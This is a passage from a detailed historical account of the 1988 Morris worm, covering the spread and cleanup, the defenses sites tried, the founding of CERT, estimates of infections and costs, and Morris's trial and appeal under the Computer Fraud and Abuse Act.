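| 11:49 p.m. | University of Utah | The worm enters a gateway, where the load average reaches 100 within an hour |
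| 12:21 a.m. | Princeton | The main computer reaches a load average of 68 and crashes |
| 1:05 a.m. | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | The worm enters several machines |
| 2:00 a.m. | Harvard | Staff detect the worm |
| 4:00 a.m. | Purdue | The worm enters several machines |
| 7:00 a.m. | Georgia Institute of Technology | A gateway's load average starts to climb past 30 |

Many people who saw these symptoms first took them for an ordinary fault. Pascal Chesnais of the MIT Media Lab noticed strange processes after 10 p.m. and assumed that a local program had run out of control. His group killed the processes, everything seemed normal, and they went out for dinner. They later worked out that the program was arriving by email. At about 4 a.m. Richard Basch, an MIT student, saw a single error message from a development machine, but he ignored it because he had coursework to finish. When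 he came back around 8 a.m. he found many more, along with logins from old accounts that somebody should have deleted. The machine was so slow that he got only one line of output from a network command before giving up.

Spafford made the same kind of mistake. At 7:30 a.m. Purdue's machines were too overloaded for him to read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He blamed a recurring hardware problem and asked for a restart.

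Restarting a machine removed every copy of the worm, but other infected machines could soon send new ones. Staff at the MIT Statistics Center spent part of Thursday morning trying to clear their workstations, which kept reinfecting one another.

The worm was also a nuisance to machines it could not enter. One computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts through the finger service between midnight and 7:30 a.m., all from machines at Cornell. At MIT, infected computers tried to connect to gateways every second or two for hours. A NASA network manager told the MIT team that the worm seemed to be attacking network services at random, and for a while the team feared that the worm was exploiting an unknown flaw common to all of them.

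### Berkeley's first repairs

By 11:40 p.m. on Wednesday, programmers at Berkeley knew that the worm was using sendmail and trusted logins. At about 2:30 a.m., Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center wrote "We are under attack" to a mailing list for network specialists. He named five affected sites and gave a Berkeley telephone number.

The Berkeley group had emergency measures ready by 5 a.m., and Keith Bostic, one of its programmers, sent them out just before 6. One was to disable sendmail's debugging option. Sites that had the source code could rebuild the program without it, and others could overwrite the word "debug" in the machine code so that the command no longer worked. Bostic also suggested renaming the C compiler and the linker, which joins compiled pieces into a program that can run. The worm needed both tools to install itself, so renaming them blocked it however it got in,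 including through the finger service, an attack the Berkeley group had not yet discovered.

The sendmail repair had a mistake. On a machine running the altered program, anyone who connected and sent an empty line would turn on the debugging option. The worm did not do this, but a person could have, and Bostic posted a correction at 11:12 a.m.

Many administrators thought the sendmail repair was enough to stop the worm. On Thursday afternoon, Purdue staff found the worm on machines that already had the repair, and Spafford posted a warning. He complained that people at Berkeley and MIT had known about the worm's other routes into machines for more than 12 hours without publicizing them.

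Several people worked out the finger attack independently. Edward Wang of Berkeley did so at about 8 a.m. on Thursday, but his colleagues did not read his message for more than 12 hours. Two programmers at Purdue found the mechanism at about 6 p.m., but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the university. At about the same time, MIT staff saw the worm coming from a machine with the debugging option off, under a user name that only the finger service used. Bill Sommerfeld then guessed how the attack worked and tested his guess with a harmless program that made the finger service send back "Bozo!". He telephoned Berkeley, and Bostic posted a repair that evening. It arrived damaged at some sites, and many did not receive it until Friday.

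### Purdue's directory

Purdue found that administrators could block the worm without repairing any program. Creating a directory named "sh" in the folder for temporary files kept the worm from installing itself.

This worked because of how the worm named its finished program. It first deleted any existing file called "sh", then used that name unless the file was still there, in which case it chose another. But the deletion command could not remove a directory, and the test for a leftover file recognized only ordinary files. The worm therefore kept the name "sh", the linker could not write a program over a directory, and the worm had nothing to run.

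Purdue staff had the idea at a 4 p.m. meeting on Thursday. After repeated trials, they confirmed at about 9:20 p.m. that it worked, and Spafford announced it. The directory did not remove copies that were already running, and each new attack still wasted processor time on compiling. Anyone rewriting the worm could have avoided the trap by choosing a different name. But an administrator could set it up with one command, without source code or any knowledge of sendmail.

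Eichin and Rochlis later assessed the defenses that sites had tried. The table summarizes their judgments on the main ones.

| Defense | Did it stop the worm? | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting from the network | Yes | Often considerable |
| Turning off mail | No | Affected the site and others that relied on it for mail |
| Disabling sendmail's debugging option | Only together with other repairs | None for ordinary users |
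| Repairing the finger service | Only together with other repairs | None for users, but required source code |
| Renaming the compiler and linker | Yes | Users had to learn the new names |
| Creating the "sh" directory | Yes | Very little |
| Replacing weak passwords | Only together with other repairs | Affected users who had weak passwords |

### Why turning off mail backfired

Sendmail was the first route most people heard about, so many sites turned off their mail. The Media Lab did so on Wednesday night and told users in a notice that mail would stay off until someone found a way to kill the worm and to tell everyone "how to do it without using email".

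Eichin and Rochlis call shutting down mail programs a serious mistake. A machine without mail was still open to attack through the finger service, weak passwords and trusted logins, and if it was already infected, it went on attacking others. Its administrators could not receive repairs by mail, and neither could sites that relied on it to forward their mail. Operators of some major forwarding computers also shut down their mail programs, which Eichin and Rochlis say delayed important messages by as much as 20 hours. Spafford's first warning, sent at 8:18 a.m. on Thursday, reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m.

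Disconnecting from the network altogether protected a site but also cut it off from information. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between Milnet and Arpanet from 11:30 a.m. on Thursday until 11 a.m. on Friday. Boston University cut its outside connections. MIT and Berkeley kept theirs, and Eichin and Rochlis credit this for the two teams' ability to work together, although some MIT departments disconnected from the campus network. People at sites without mail used the telephone or Usenet, a system of public discussion groups, though some sites had turned Usenet off as well.

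### The warning from Morris's friend

The friend who posted the anonymous warning was Andy Sudduth of Harvard. Spafford reports that Morris had telephoned Sudduth. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, Sudduth connected to a mail computer at Brown University and sent a message under a false address to the list that Yee had used. He wrote that a virus might be loose on the Internet and gave three steps for stopping it: turn off or repair the finger service, remove sendmail's debugging option, and turn off the service that let users run commands remotely with a password. He ended by saying he hoped it was all a hoax.

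The record of the warning's journey, which Eichin and Rochlis reproduce, suggests that it was held up mainly at a single computer. The message went from Harvard through Brown to a forwarding computer called relay.cs.net in 13 minutes. It stayed there until 2:23 a.m. on Saturday, almost 47 hours later, then moved on to the computer at SRI that ran the mailing list. It reached MIT at 5:59 a.m. People commonly blame the delay instead on the worm clogging the network, and Spafford too blames the load on networks and machines.

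Eichin and Rochlis say the message was delayed 20 hours at the relay and another six before it reached MIT. Subtracting the clock times gives roughly these figures if one ignores the dates and the difference between Pacific and Eastern time. Their 20-hour maximum for delayed mail in general may come from the same calculation, in which case it is too low.

They say that the relay was "off the air" for most of the crisis and that its mail program was among those shut down. If so, the warning was delayed mostly by people's response to the worm and less by congestion. The record does not include the operators' reasons, but a heavy load may have been one. The mailing list was also slow even under normal conditions. Two Berkeley programmers said that the only way to get a message through quickly was to call Mark Lottor at SRI and ask him to push it through by hand.

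The *New York Times* described the list as an obscure bulletin board, which Eichin and Rochlis strongly dispute. It was a sensible place for the warning, and prompt delivery would have helped, since Sudduth described the finger flaw more than four hours before Wang worked it out. It is less clear how much it would have helped. Sudduth's steps left trusted logins open, so the worm could still have spread within departments. Some administrators might have distrusted an unsigned message from a false address. Bostic's advice to rename the compiler, which blocked every route, went out less than two and a half hours after Sudduth's message. When the warning arrived, most sites had already removed the worm. Sudduth admitted on Saturday afternoon that he had written the warning, and said he had stayed anonymous because he did not want to explain how he knew.

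### Keeping the code private

On Saturday, members of a mailing list that Spafford had set up for people fighting the worm argued over whether to publish the decompiled code. The MIT team and most of the other groups that had the code kept it private because they feared someone would use it to make a destructive version, but they wanted to publish descriptions of how the worm worked. Jerry Saltzer, an MIT professor, argued that the code should eventually be published too, and the MIT team left that possibility open.

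The policy soon caused a dispute. On 9 November Rich Kulawiec of Purdue offered other members of the list a disassembler and the listing it had produced from the worm. The National Computer Security Center called several people at Purdue to have the listing removed, the matter reached the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis thought the center should have worried about the decompiled version instead, because it was ready to compile and run, whereas any infected site could easily have produced the same listing. A partly decompiled copy also appeared on the list after several days in a mail queue. Rumors about the two releases led some reporters to believe that the worm had broken out again.

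### The end of the cleanup

Bostic posted his final fixes for sendmail and the finger service late on Friday afternoon, along with joke fixes for the bugs in the worm. By Tuesday 8 November most machines were back on the Internet and traffic was close to normal. Monitoring equipment kept recording infection attempts until early December, apparently from copies still running. Some sites stayed disconnected for more than three weeks because they doubted their machines were safe.

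Sites that had the UNIX source code recovered fastest. Others depended on manufacturers for repairs, and GAO heard that several manufacturers had still not supplied them more than a month later. Officials at one large manufacturer said it sold three or four computer designs, each with several versions of UNIX, so it had to prepare about 12 versions of a single repair. It also had to check that a repair did not create a new security hole. Some sites had nobody who could judge the advice they received. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory got conflicting instructions and had trouble deciding which to trust because they had no UNIX expert on site.

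### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

The best-known estimate of the worm's reach, 6,000 machines, started as a guess. Late on Thursday evening a Boston television crew interviewed James Bruce, MIT's vice president for information systems, and Jeff Schiller, who managed the campus network. Bruce and Schiller said that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked with them on the response, call the 10 percent "a pure guess" that seemed reasonable at the time. Some reporters explained that they had applied MIT's percentage to the whole Internet to get 6,000. Many others left out the calculation and wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

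Paul Graham, a friend of Morris who was at Harvard in 1988, later gave a similar account. He says he was there when people came up with the figure by guessing that about 60,000 computers were attached to the Internet and that the worm might have infected 10 percent of them. He doesn't mention MIT, and he describes the 60,000 as a guess, although that number came from Lottor's count. He may have been remembering a different conversation, but in both accounts nobody had measured the 10 percent.

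GAO objected that the share of vulnerable machines at other sites differed from MIT's. The few local reports support this. The worm could not infect any machines at the University of Pennsylvania. At SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines in one center and found the worm on a third to a half of them. A message from Stanford said that the worm had reached most of the university's UNIX machines and mentioned a figure of about 2,500.

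Clifford Stoll, a Harvard researcher and astronomer known for tracking a computer intruder, gave GAO the lower estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 infected computers. In his 1989 book *The Cuckoo's Egg*, he wrote that he had surveyed the network and found that the worm infected 2,000 computers within 15 hours. He at least based his estimate on asking people, but he did so over a network that many sites had left, so he could have missed some of the worst cases. If the Stanford message means that the worm infected most of 2,500 machines, Stanford alone had more than 1,000 infections, the low end of his range.

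Spafford wrote that the worm affected less than 5 percent of machines on the network, which would be under 3,000. Hilarie Orman, in *The Morris Worm*, estimates at least one computer in 20, which would be 3,000 or more. Neither explains the figure. Orman also points out that nobody ever mapped the worm's spread, because each site fixed its own machines and moved on. Many sites had also kept too few logs or had already deleted them. A total of 2,000 to 3,000 therefore has the most support. The evidence does not rule out 6,000, but nobody has supported that figure with anything better than the original guess.

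### What the worm cost

The cost estimates are even less precise. Stoll told GAO that total losses were between $100,000 and $10 million, which would be $50 to $5,000 per machine if divided among 2,000 machines. GAO did not endorse the range. It noted that nobody knew how many machines the worm had infected and that the staff time spent on it probably varied from site to site.

GAO obtained loss estimates from two large government sites. NASA's Ames Research Center put its losses at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore at $100,000, mostly in staff time. If both are right, the bottom of Stoll's range is too low, since these two sites alone lost $172,500. The site estimates are more reliable than the national total because each site knew who had worked on the problem, but staff time is hard to price when the people doing the work were already on salary.

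The Second Circuit's opinion in Morris's case estimates that dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each installation. The opinion gives no total, and the court didn't need one because the appeal was not about the size of the losses. A national total cannot be calculated from this range because nobody knows how many installations were affected or how many had costs near each end of it.

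### The founding of CERT

The people who stopped the worm mostly knew one another, and this informal network had weaknesses. Users who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Administrators could not be sure that a fix sent by email came from Berkeley. When the MIT team telephoned Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, the person who answered suspected a trick. The team gave him a number he could check in a public directory, but he never called back.

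Those who met government officials on 8 November recommended a permanent center for such emergencies. By then William Scherlis of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was working on a similar idea. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), he wrote to DARPA's head proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They agreed to base the team there.

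Spafford gives a different origin for the team, saying that a break-in on 29 November prompted DARPA to set it up. An intruder entered a Milnet computer through a flaw in a file-transfer program, and officials again cut the links between Milnet and Arpanet. The Defense Communications Agency described this as a "test", which added to two days of confusion. If the 14 November date is right, DARPA had already decided to set up the team, though the break-in may have hurried the announcement.

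The Defense Department announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December 1988, less than five weeks after the worm. Its job was to respond to threats to the network, coordinate research, find and repair flaws in software, and make users more aware of security. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) reports that DARPA and the Software Engineering Institute, which ran CERT, had only "a handshake agreement" when the team was announced. It also reports that CERT got its first call that night, and that its manager, Richard Pethia, needed until the end of the week to find four people to work on it part-time.

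Some of the first staff had no experience in computer security. Mark Zajicek, who had a degree in electrical engineering and bioengineering, answered the telephone, took down what callers told him and passed it to people with the right technical knowledge. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, saw how this worked and decided she could do it too. She later became a leader in helping other organizations start their own teams. Most staff did not belong to the circle of UNIX programmers who had stopped the worm, so callers had to trust CERT as an institution. In June 1989 the team hired Ken van Wyk, who had started a mailing list on computer viruses the year before. Spafford, an active member of that list, helped recruit him.

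CERT dealt with emergencies on Arpanet and Milnet, and other networks could not count on its help. Spafford worried that separate teams might become rivals or fail to coordinate during the next attack. Other teams soon appeared. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes a center at SRI that the Defense Communications Agency set up after CERT, because Milnet still had no central place for distributing security repairs. In June 1989 GAO judged these efforts useful but not enough. It wanted the President's science adviser to help create a group of federal agencies that would set security policy for the whole Internet.

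### From one team to a network

Scherlis recalled in the magazine Communications of the ACM that CERT's founders had expected it to be one of many teams. Building a network of them took years. CERT and the government's standards institute began holding invitation-only workshops in the summer of 1989, and 79 people registered for the first. A few months later a worm called WANK spread through computers on DECnet, a separate type of network. Slayton and Clarke report that analysts at different sites studied it independently and made small errors that kept them from realizing they all had the same worm.

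In 1990 CERT and ten other teams formed the "CERT System" to coordinate their work. Nine of the 11 members were US government agencies, and only one, a French team, was from outside the US. In 1992 the group became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), partly because the old name suggested that the group centered on CERT. *Communications of the ACM* dates FIRST to 1990, apparently counting from the earlier group. To join, new teams needed a nomination from an existing member and approval from two-thirds of the steering committee, because the members could no longer all know one another.

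FIRST formed about two years after the worm as a small, mainly American network. When the standards institute announced it in March 1993, five of its 21 teams came from several European countries and the rest from the United States. By September 1996 it had 59 members, 42 of them American. Japanese and Korean teams joined in 1998 and South American teams in 2002. FIRST reached every inhabited continent when African teams joined in 2010, more than two decades after the worm.

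CERT could publicize flaws and repairs but could not make manufacturers write safer programs. Orman wrote in 2003 that CERT's database held at least 200 reports of flaws like the one Morris had used in the finger service. It also held 50 reports about sendmail, two of them from that year.

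## Intent, the Cornell inquiry and the trial

While DARPA was setting up CERT, Cornell and a federal grand jury were investigating Morris. Both needed to know what he had meant to do. They could learn only part of that from the worm's code and had to learn the rest from people, but Morris said nothing in public for more than a year.

Calling the outage an accident conflates several questions about what Morris intended. The evidence is strong that he meant to release the worm, enter other people's computers without permission and reach a great many of them. There is very little evidence that he meant to stop people from using those computers.

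### What Morris told the jury

Morris testified at his trial on 18 January 1990 that he had wanted to see whether he could write a program that would "spread as widely as possible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Student Tells How ‘Worm’ Went Wild* (1990). To help it spread, he had collected passwords from universities and decoded them without permission. He said he had tried to make the worm both harmless and hard to remove.

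Morris released the worm at about 8 p.m., went out to dinner, and came back about three hours later to find Cornell's computer responding slowly. He considered sending out a second worm to find and stop the first, but the first had behaved so unpredictably ("I couldn't control it," he said) that he decided against it.

Morris faced up to five years in prison, so he had an obvious reason to say that he meant no harm. But much of this testimony hurt him, because he admitted taking passwords and wanting the worm to go as far as it could. He also did not invent the claim of a mistake for the jury. In November 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Virus Suspect’s Files Seized by FBI* reported that he had told associates about a programming error and said he had not intended the worm to multiply rapidly. The outage was already national news by then, however, so he had reason to play down his intentions.

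*Morris Trial and NPR* (Templeton, 1990) reposts a United Press International report of testimony about the preparations by Dawson Dean, a classmate of Morris. On 28 October 1988, five days before the release, Morris let Dean read a list of more than 400 passwords he had decoded. UNIX could scramble each password in 4,096 ways, so this took a lot of computing, and Dean had the impression that a Cornell computer had spent four days on it. Morris told him he had done it basically to see if it was possible. He then showed Dean that he could enter a computer at MIT without the machine registering his presence.

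Dean's account is good evidence that the break-ins were deliberate. Morris had practiced getting into MIT unseen, and he later started the worm on an MIT machine. The list may also have gone into the worm, which carried 432 likely passwords. On cross-examination, Dean attributed Morris's interest in breaking security to an inquisitive mind, which fits what Morris said about his purpose but doesn't make the break-ins less deliberate. According to *Fancy Bear se va de phishing* (Anaya Multimedia), the Spanish edition of a history of hacking by Scott Shapiro of Yale, Dean also remembered seeing Morris at a terminal around eight on the night of the release.

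### Measuring the network or exposing its weaknesses

Other accounts say Morris had a more useful purpose than seeing how far a program could go. According to the Computer History Museum's *Robert T. Morris*, he apologized in 2008 and said he had been trying to estimate the size of the Internet.

The code slightly supports this explanation. The worm was meant to send one byte to Berkeley for about every 15 infections, so someone counting the bytes could have estimated the number of infections. But this would have been a poor way to measure the Internet, because it would have missed every computer the worm could not enter and counted some others repeatedly. Lottor had just counted the Internet's hosts from its directory without breaking into any of them. The explanation also appeared 20 years later, and it differs from the purpose Morris gave under oath.

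More evidence supports the Second Circuit's account, that Morris wanted to demonstrate weak security. He had lectured on the subject to people responsible for it. *New York Times on the Morris Trial* (McDonald, 1990) quotes a newspaper report about a videotape of a talk that Morris gave at the National Security Agency in 1987, at his father's request, on how to get into computers illicitly. He gave a similar talk at the Naval Research Laboratory that year. His lawyer, Thomas Guidoboni, wanted to use the tape to show that Morris had acted responsibly on security. The prosecution also planned to use it, and Guidoboni admitted that it could harm his client if the jury saw it without knowing the circumstances. Morris's father refused to describe the audience, saying that would disclose classified information.

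The tape shows that Morris knew how to tell officials about security flaws without using them on strangers' computers. The essay *The Morris Worm* points out that academic computer scientists later routinely demonstrated flaws to force manufacturers to fix them, but mostly by publishing papers. No one has found any announcement prepared by Morris, and he hid both the worm and its origin.

Morris disguised the worm, released it through MIT and programmed it to ignore, one time in seven, a reply that a computer already had a copy, in case the reply was false. This shows that he expected administrators to object. He therefore knew that he was acting against the wishes of the people whose computers he was using, whatever he hoped to show or learn. The concealment does not prove that he wanted to do damage, because even a harmless worm would have needed to stay hidden to spread far before people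 removed it.

Before the trial, Spafford listed conjectures about the motive, ranging from a failed experiment to unconscious revenge on Morris's father. He found it odd that so many people claimed to know the motive from the program's behavior, and he quoted a colleague's suggestion that Morris might have written the worm to impress the actress Jodie Foster. Morris's testimony later provided some evidence of his motive. The best-supported explanation is that he was curious about how far the worm could spread, though he may also have wanted to expose weak security.

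### The Cornell commission

Cornell's provost, Robert Barker, appointed six people to investigate: the university's vice president for information technologies, a law professor, two computer scientists, a physicist and a university lawyer. They interviewed staff and students at Cornell and Harvard, and examined telephone records and the files in Morris's computer account. They did not interview Morris or another important witness, his friend Paul Graham, whom they could not reach. Morris had visited Harvard about two weeks before the release, and on 26 October Graham emailed him to ask, "Any news on the brilliant project?" The commission could not find out what Graham meant. Barker then held the report back for six weeks because both the prosecutors and Morris's lawyer asked him to.

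Meredith's article on the Cornell commission's report appeared in April 1989. Comer (1989) posted the fullest copy of the article, including the list of findings, to Usenet under the title *a nice summary of the Cornell report*. The commission concluded that Morris had worked alone and had told nobody at Cornell about the worm. He probably meant it to spread widely but not to destroy files. The commission found no evidence that he wanted it to multiply uncontrollably. After releasing it, he made "only minimal efforts" to stop it and did not tell anyone in a position of responsibility.

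Spafford was less willing to rule out something worse, writing that comments in Morris's own code, which the commission had reported, "suggested even more sinister possibilities". He did not explain what these were. Morris's source code would be better evidence of his intentions than the decompiled code, because compiling a program removes its comments. But the commission had seen those comments and found no evidence that he planned for the worm to copy itself uncontrollably.

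The commission called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and a case of "reckless disregard". In law, a reckless person usually knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a sensible person would have seen. The commission did not clearly choose between the two. It suggested that Morris might have been so absorbed in his program that he never considered its effects, which sounds negligent.

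The Second Circuit's statement of the facts fits recklessness better. By that account, Morris made the worm check for existing copies because he knew that too many could crash a computer. He then deliberately weakened the check and released the worm with no means of stopping it. A test on a few isolated machines, like the one the MIT team later ran, might have shown him how often copies would meet. It remains unknown how likely he thought an overload was. He may have believed that weekly shutdowns had reduced the risk to almost nothing. If so, he was badly wrong but less reckless than the commission thought.

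### The argument over blame

Computer scientists disagreed about what Morris deserved. Spafford describes one group who thought the release was an accident or a failed experiment and wanted no punishment. Some of them said that Morris should be rewarded and that the manufacturers and operators of the affected machines should be punished for their poor security. Other computer scientists wanted him to spend time in a federal prison. The commission did not claim to have done a survey, but its impression was that most favored discipline that would not ruin his career.

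Spafford compared blaming the sites to blaming an arson victim because her house was not fireproof. Many sites had no UNIX source code, no money for new software and nobody who could have made the repairs. His argument is strong for those sites but weaker for the software's suppliers, since Berkeley had heard about sendmail's debugging option and still shipped it turned on. The suppliers' carelessness explains how the worm got in so easily, but it did not give anyone permission to break in.

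The commission took a similar view. It refused to credit Morris with raising awareness of security, which it called an accidental by-product, and said that society does not excuse burglary because it makes people more careful about locks. It also denied that the worm was a work of genius, since many students could have written it if they already knew about the flaws. But it did not blame him for failing to report the flaws, because universities and manufacturers disagreed about whether reporting a flaw helped or merely advertised it, and nobody had given him clear guidance. The commission thought the release was out of character, given his earlier efforts to improve security at Harvard and elsewhere.

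Cornell suspended Morris for at least a year and required its computer science faculty to approve any return. Spafford thought overreacting to a brief disruption would be a mistake, but he worried that excusing Morris would encourage others to break into computers and then say they had meant no damage.

Opinion of Morris softened as he built a respectable career. In Computerwoche's *Where is Robert Morris now*, Spafford says that prosecutors might have done better to charge a misdemeanor and that Morris deserves consideration for a pardon. In the same article, Eric Allman, who wrote sendmail, doubts anyone believed Morris was trying to destroy the Internet, and the security researcher Steven Bellovin says Morris wanted to show that the network had security problems but got the arithmetic of exponential growth wrong. All three are judging Morris's character after years of good conduct, and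 none offers new evidence about 1988.

### The charge and the sentence

The Justice Department took more than eight months to bring a case. Markoff (1989), in *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network*, reported on 26 July 1989 that a grand jury in Syracuse, New York, had charged Morris with a single felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Later writers often call him the first person convicted under the Act, but reporters at the time made the narrower claim that he was the first person charged under this provision.

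The provision was section 1030(a)(5)(A) of title 18 of the United States Code. To convict, the jury had to find that Morris:

- intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer", a category that included computers used exclusively by the US government
- did so without authorization
- altered, damaged or destroyed information, or prevented authorized use of a computer or its information
- thereby caused losses of at least $1,000 in a year

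The worm had destroyed no files, but the government did not need to prove that it had, because slowing a computer until people could not use it was enough. The loss was also easy to show. A manager from the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory testified that removing the worm had cost his laboratory alone more than $10,000, and that the worm had never endangered the cancer patients at the center.

The jury convicted Morris later in January 1990, and Judge Howard Munson sentenced him on 4 May. Lawrence Kestenbaum, a Cornell graduate student and lawyer, watched the hearing and described it in Computer Underground Digest's *Observation of Robert Morris Sentencing* (1990). Most of the argument was about the federal sentencing guidelines, which assign each crime a level of seriousness and tie it to a range of prison terms. The pre-sentence report treated the offense as fraud and deceit, added points for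 Morris's special skills, and calculated a prison term of a little under two years. Guidoboni replied that Morris had deceived nobody for gain, and that the offense was closest to destruction of property, which had a lower level.

Munson accepted neither comparison. He said that none of the guidelines applied or was even analogous, which left him free to choose the sentence. He imposed three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine, with no restitution to the sites. Kestenbaum remembered the fine as $10,000, but the Second Circuit gives $10,050.

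Accounts of what the prosecution wanted differ. The Roanoke Times (1990), using an Associated Press story, reported that prosecutors had asked for the maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine and had sought at least some jail time. Kestenbaum heard them say very little, and in his account the prosecutor acknowledged that the judge might want to depart from the guidelines and hoped only for some time in jail. Prosecutors may have requested the maximum in writing before the hearing, or the reporter may have mistaken the legal maximum for a request. Kestenbaum thought the light sentence would surprise no one who knew the courts, because Morris had no record of crime, drugs, violence or greed and was unlikely to do anything similar again.

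### Whether "intentionally" covered the damage

Morris appealed, and three judges heard *United States v. Morris*, 928 F.2d 504 (2d Cir. 1991), on 4 December 1990 and decided it on 7 March 1991. The provision punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and thereby causes damage or prevents its use. The main issue was whether "intentionally" applied only to the access or also to the harm. Morris argued that it applied to both, so the government had to prove that he meant to stop people from using their computers, not just that he meant to get in.

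In December 1988, long before the trial, a Florida prosecutor told The Harvard Crimson (*`Virus' Inquiry Hears Vital Harvard Testimony*, 1988) that Morris could still be guilty even if the worm had grown "beyond expectations", because intending to enter a system might make him responsible for the damage that followed.

The government relied partly on a comma that separated the words about access from the words about damage. The judges did not think the comma could settle the question, because courts had often read an adverb like "intentionally" as applying to later parts of a sentence despite punctuation. They looked instead at how Congress had written the law.

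The legislative history gave Morris good evidence that the crime required intent to cause damage. The Senate committee's report described the new provision as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data belonging to others. The House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony, and a member of the committee repeated the phrase in debate. The word "malicious" strongly suggests that the damage had to be intentional.

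The judges gave more weight to the provision's earlier wording. The 1984 version covered anyone who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization and "knowingly" used, changed or destroyed information in it or prevented its use. In 1986 Congress replaced the first "knowingly" with "intentionally" and dropped the second. The government said this showed that prosecutors no longer had to prove a defendant's state of mind about the damage.

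The government pointed out that other subsections of the 1986 Act still mentioned the defendant's state of mind twice. Morris replied that they had to, because each part required a different state of mind. For example, one subsection covered a person who knowingly accessed a computer and then obtained secrets with intent or reason to believe that the secrets would harm the United States. Where Congress wanted the same state of mind throughout, he said, it needed to mention it only once. The judges called this plausible but found that it could not explain the 1984 law, which used the same word for both parts and still repeated it.

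The judges also considered why Congress had changed "knowingly" to "intentionally". The concern in the Senate report was for people who "stumble into" someone else's files by mistake, and a stricter test for access was enough to protect them. The judges therefore dismissed the committees' remarks about intentional damage as "isolated language" and held that the government had to prove only intentional access.

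The comparison with the 1984 law is a good argument, but it isn't conclusive. Congress might have dropped the second adverb just to shorten the sentence, and the House committee was describing this provision when it spoke of malicious damage. Courts sometimes resolve such doubts in the defendant's favor. Under the holding, the jury could have believed everything Morris said about his mistake and still found him guilty, so his conviction doesn't show whether he intended the overload.

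Other defendants tried the same argument. Law professor Orin Kerr notes in the *New York University Law Review* that disputes over state of mind under laws against unauthorized access have arisen only where the law also requires damage. Defendants in those cases admitted knowing they had no permission to enter but denied intending any harm. Kerr cites *United States v. Sablan* (1996), in which another federal appeals court rejected that defense.

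### Whether Morris had permission

Morris also argued that he had not accessed computers "without authorization" but had at most exceeded his authorized access, which the provision did not punish. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all on the Internet, and anyone with such an account could send mail to other computers and query their finger services about users.

The judges based their answer on how he had used those services. He "did not send or read mail" or look up other users. He had found holes in both programs that gave him "a special and unauthorized access route" into other computers, which the judges considered unrelated to the programs' intended function. The fact that a service accepted requests from anyone did not mean that everyone had permission to run programs on the machine.

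This test can be hard to apply. The worm used sendmail's debugging option much as sendmail's programmers had designed it, though not for the testing they intended. The judges accepted that some uses of mail or finger might fall in a "nebulous area" but thought Morris was well outside it. They did not have to base the conviction on those two services, because the worm also guessed passwords to get into computers where Morris had no account. That is hard to describe as exceeding his permission, since he had none. The trial judge had similarly allowed that Morris may only have exceeded his access when he inserted the worm into the first computer, but held that he had no authority to send it on to others.

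Morris also relied on the Senate report, which said the provision was aimed at "outsiders", people with no permission to use any federal interest computer. He had legitimate access to some, so he was not an outsider. The judges cited the same report's discussion of a neighboring subsection, where the committee said the law would cover trespass between government departments. A Labor Department employee could therefore commit a crime by entering an FBI computer. If that was a crime, permission to use one computer could not protect someone who broke into another.

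Morris further weakened this part of his appeal by saying that he should have been charged under subsection (a)(3), which made trespassing in government computers a misdemeanor. Like the felony, that offense required access without authorization. If he had committed it, he had entered at least the government machines without authorization, and the felony required only damage or loss in addition.

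Finally, Morris complained that the trial judge had refused to define "authorization" for the jury or to tell it that an "outsider" must lack access to every federal interest computer. The appeal judges held that the word was in common use and needed no definition. They thought the proposed instruction misstated the law, and that discussing "exceeding authorized access" might have led jurors to acquit because some of his conduct fitted that description. They upheld the conviction.

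### How Congress changed the law

In 1994 Congress wrote the distinction that Morris had wanted into the Act. It replaced the provision with two offenses: a felony for people who sent a program intending to cause damage, and a misdemeanor for people who recklessly disregarded the risk of it. Someone who caused damage by mistake could still be convicted if they had been reckless, but neither offense covered accidental damage without recklessness.

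Congress closed the gap in 1996. The new version covered anyone who knowingly transmitted a program and intentionally caused damage. It also covered anyone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and caused damage, with a heavier penalty if the person had been reckless. Congress made further significant changes between 2007 and 2010, according to the Department of Justice's *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* (2010), but kept these three levels. The table gives the usual maximum prison terms for a first offense.

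| State of mind about the damage | 1986 Act, as the Second Circuit read it | Current Act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Five years | Ten years |
| Reckless | Five years | Five years |
| Neither | Five years | One year |

The longer prison terms in the current Act apply only if the damage is serious enough, for example if it causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year or affects ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum is one year.

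Under the current wording, a prosecutor could still convict someone who did what Morris did without proving that he wanted any computer to fail. For a misdemeanor, it would be enough to prove that the defendant broke in intentionally and caused damage and loss. For a felony under these damage provisions, the prosecutor would have to prove at least recklessness. The jury would then need to decide whether the defendant understood the risk of an overload when he let one copy in seven skip the check, which Morris's jury did not decide.

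## Other programs that spread further than their authors meant

Whether Morris should have foreseen an overload depends partly on what programmers already knew about self-copying programs. By November 1988 at least two such programs had spread further than their authors intended, and a leading computing journal had published an account of one of them. Unlike Morris's worm, neither program broke into the computers it reached.

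### Creeper

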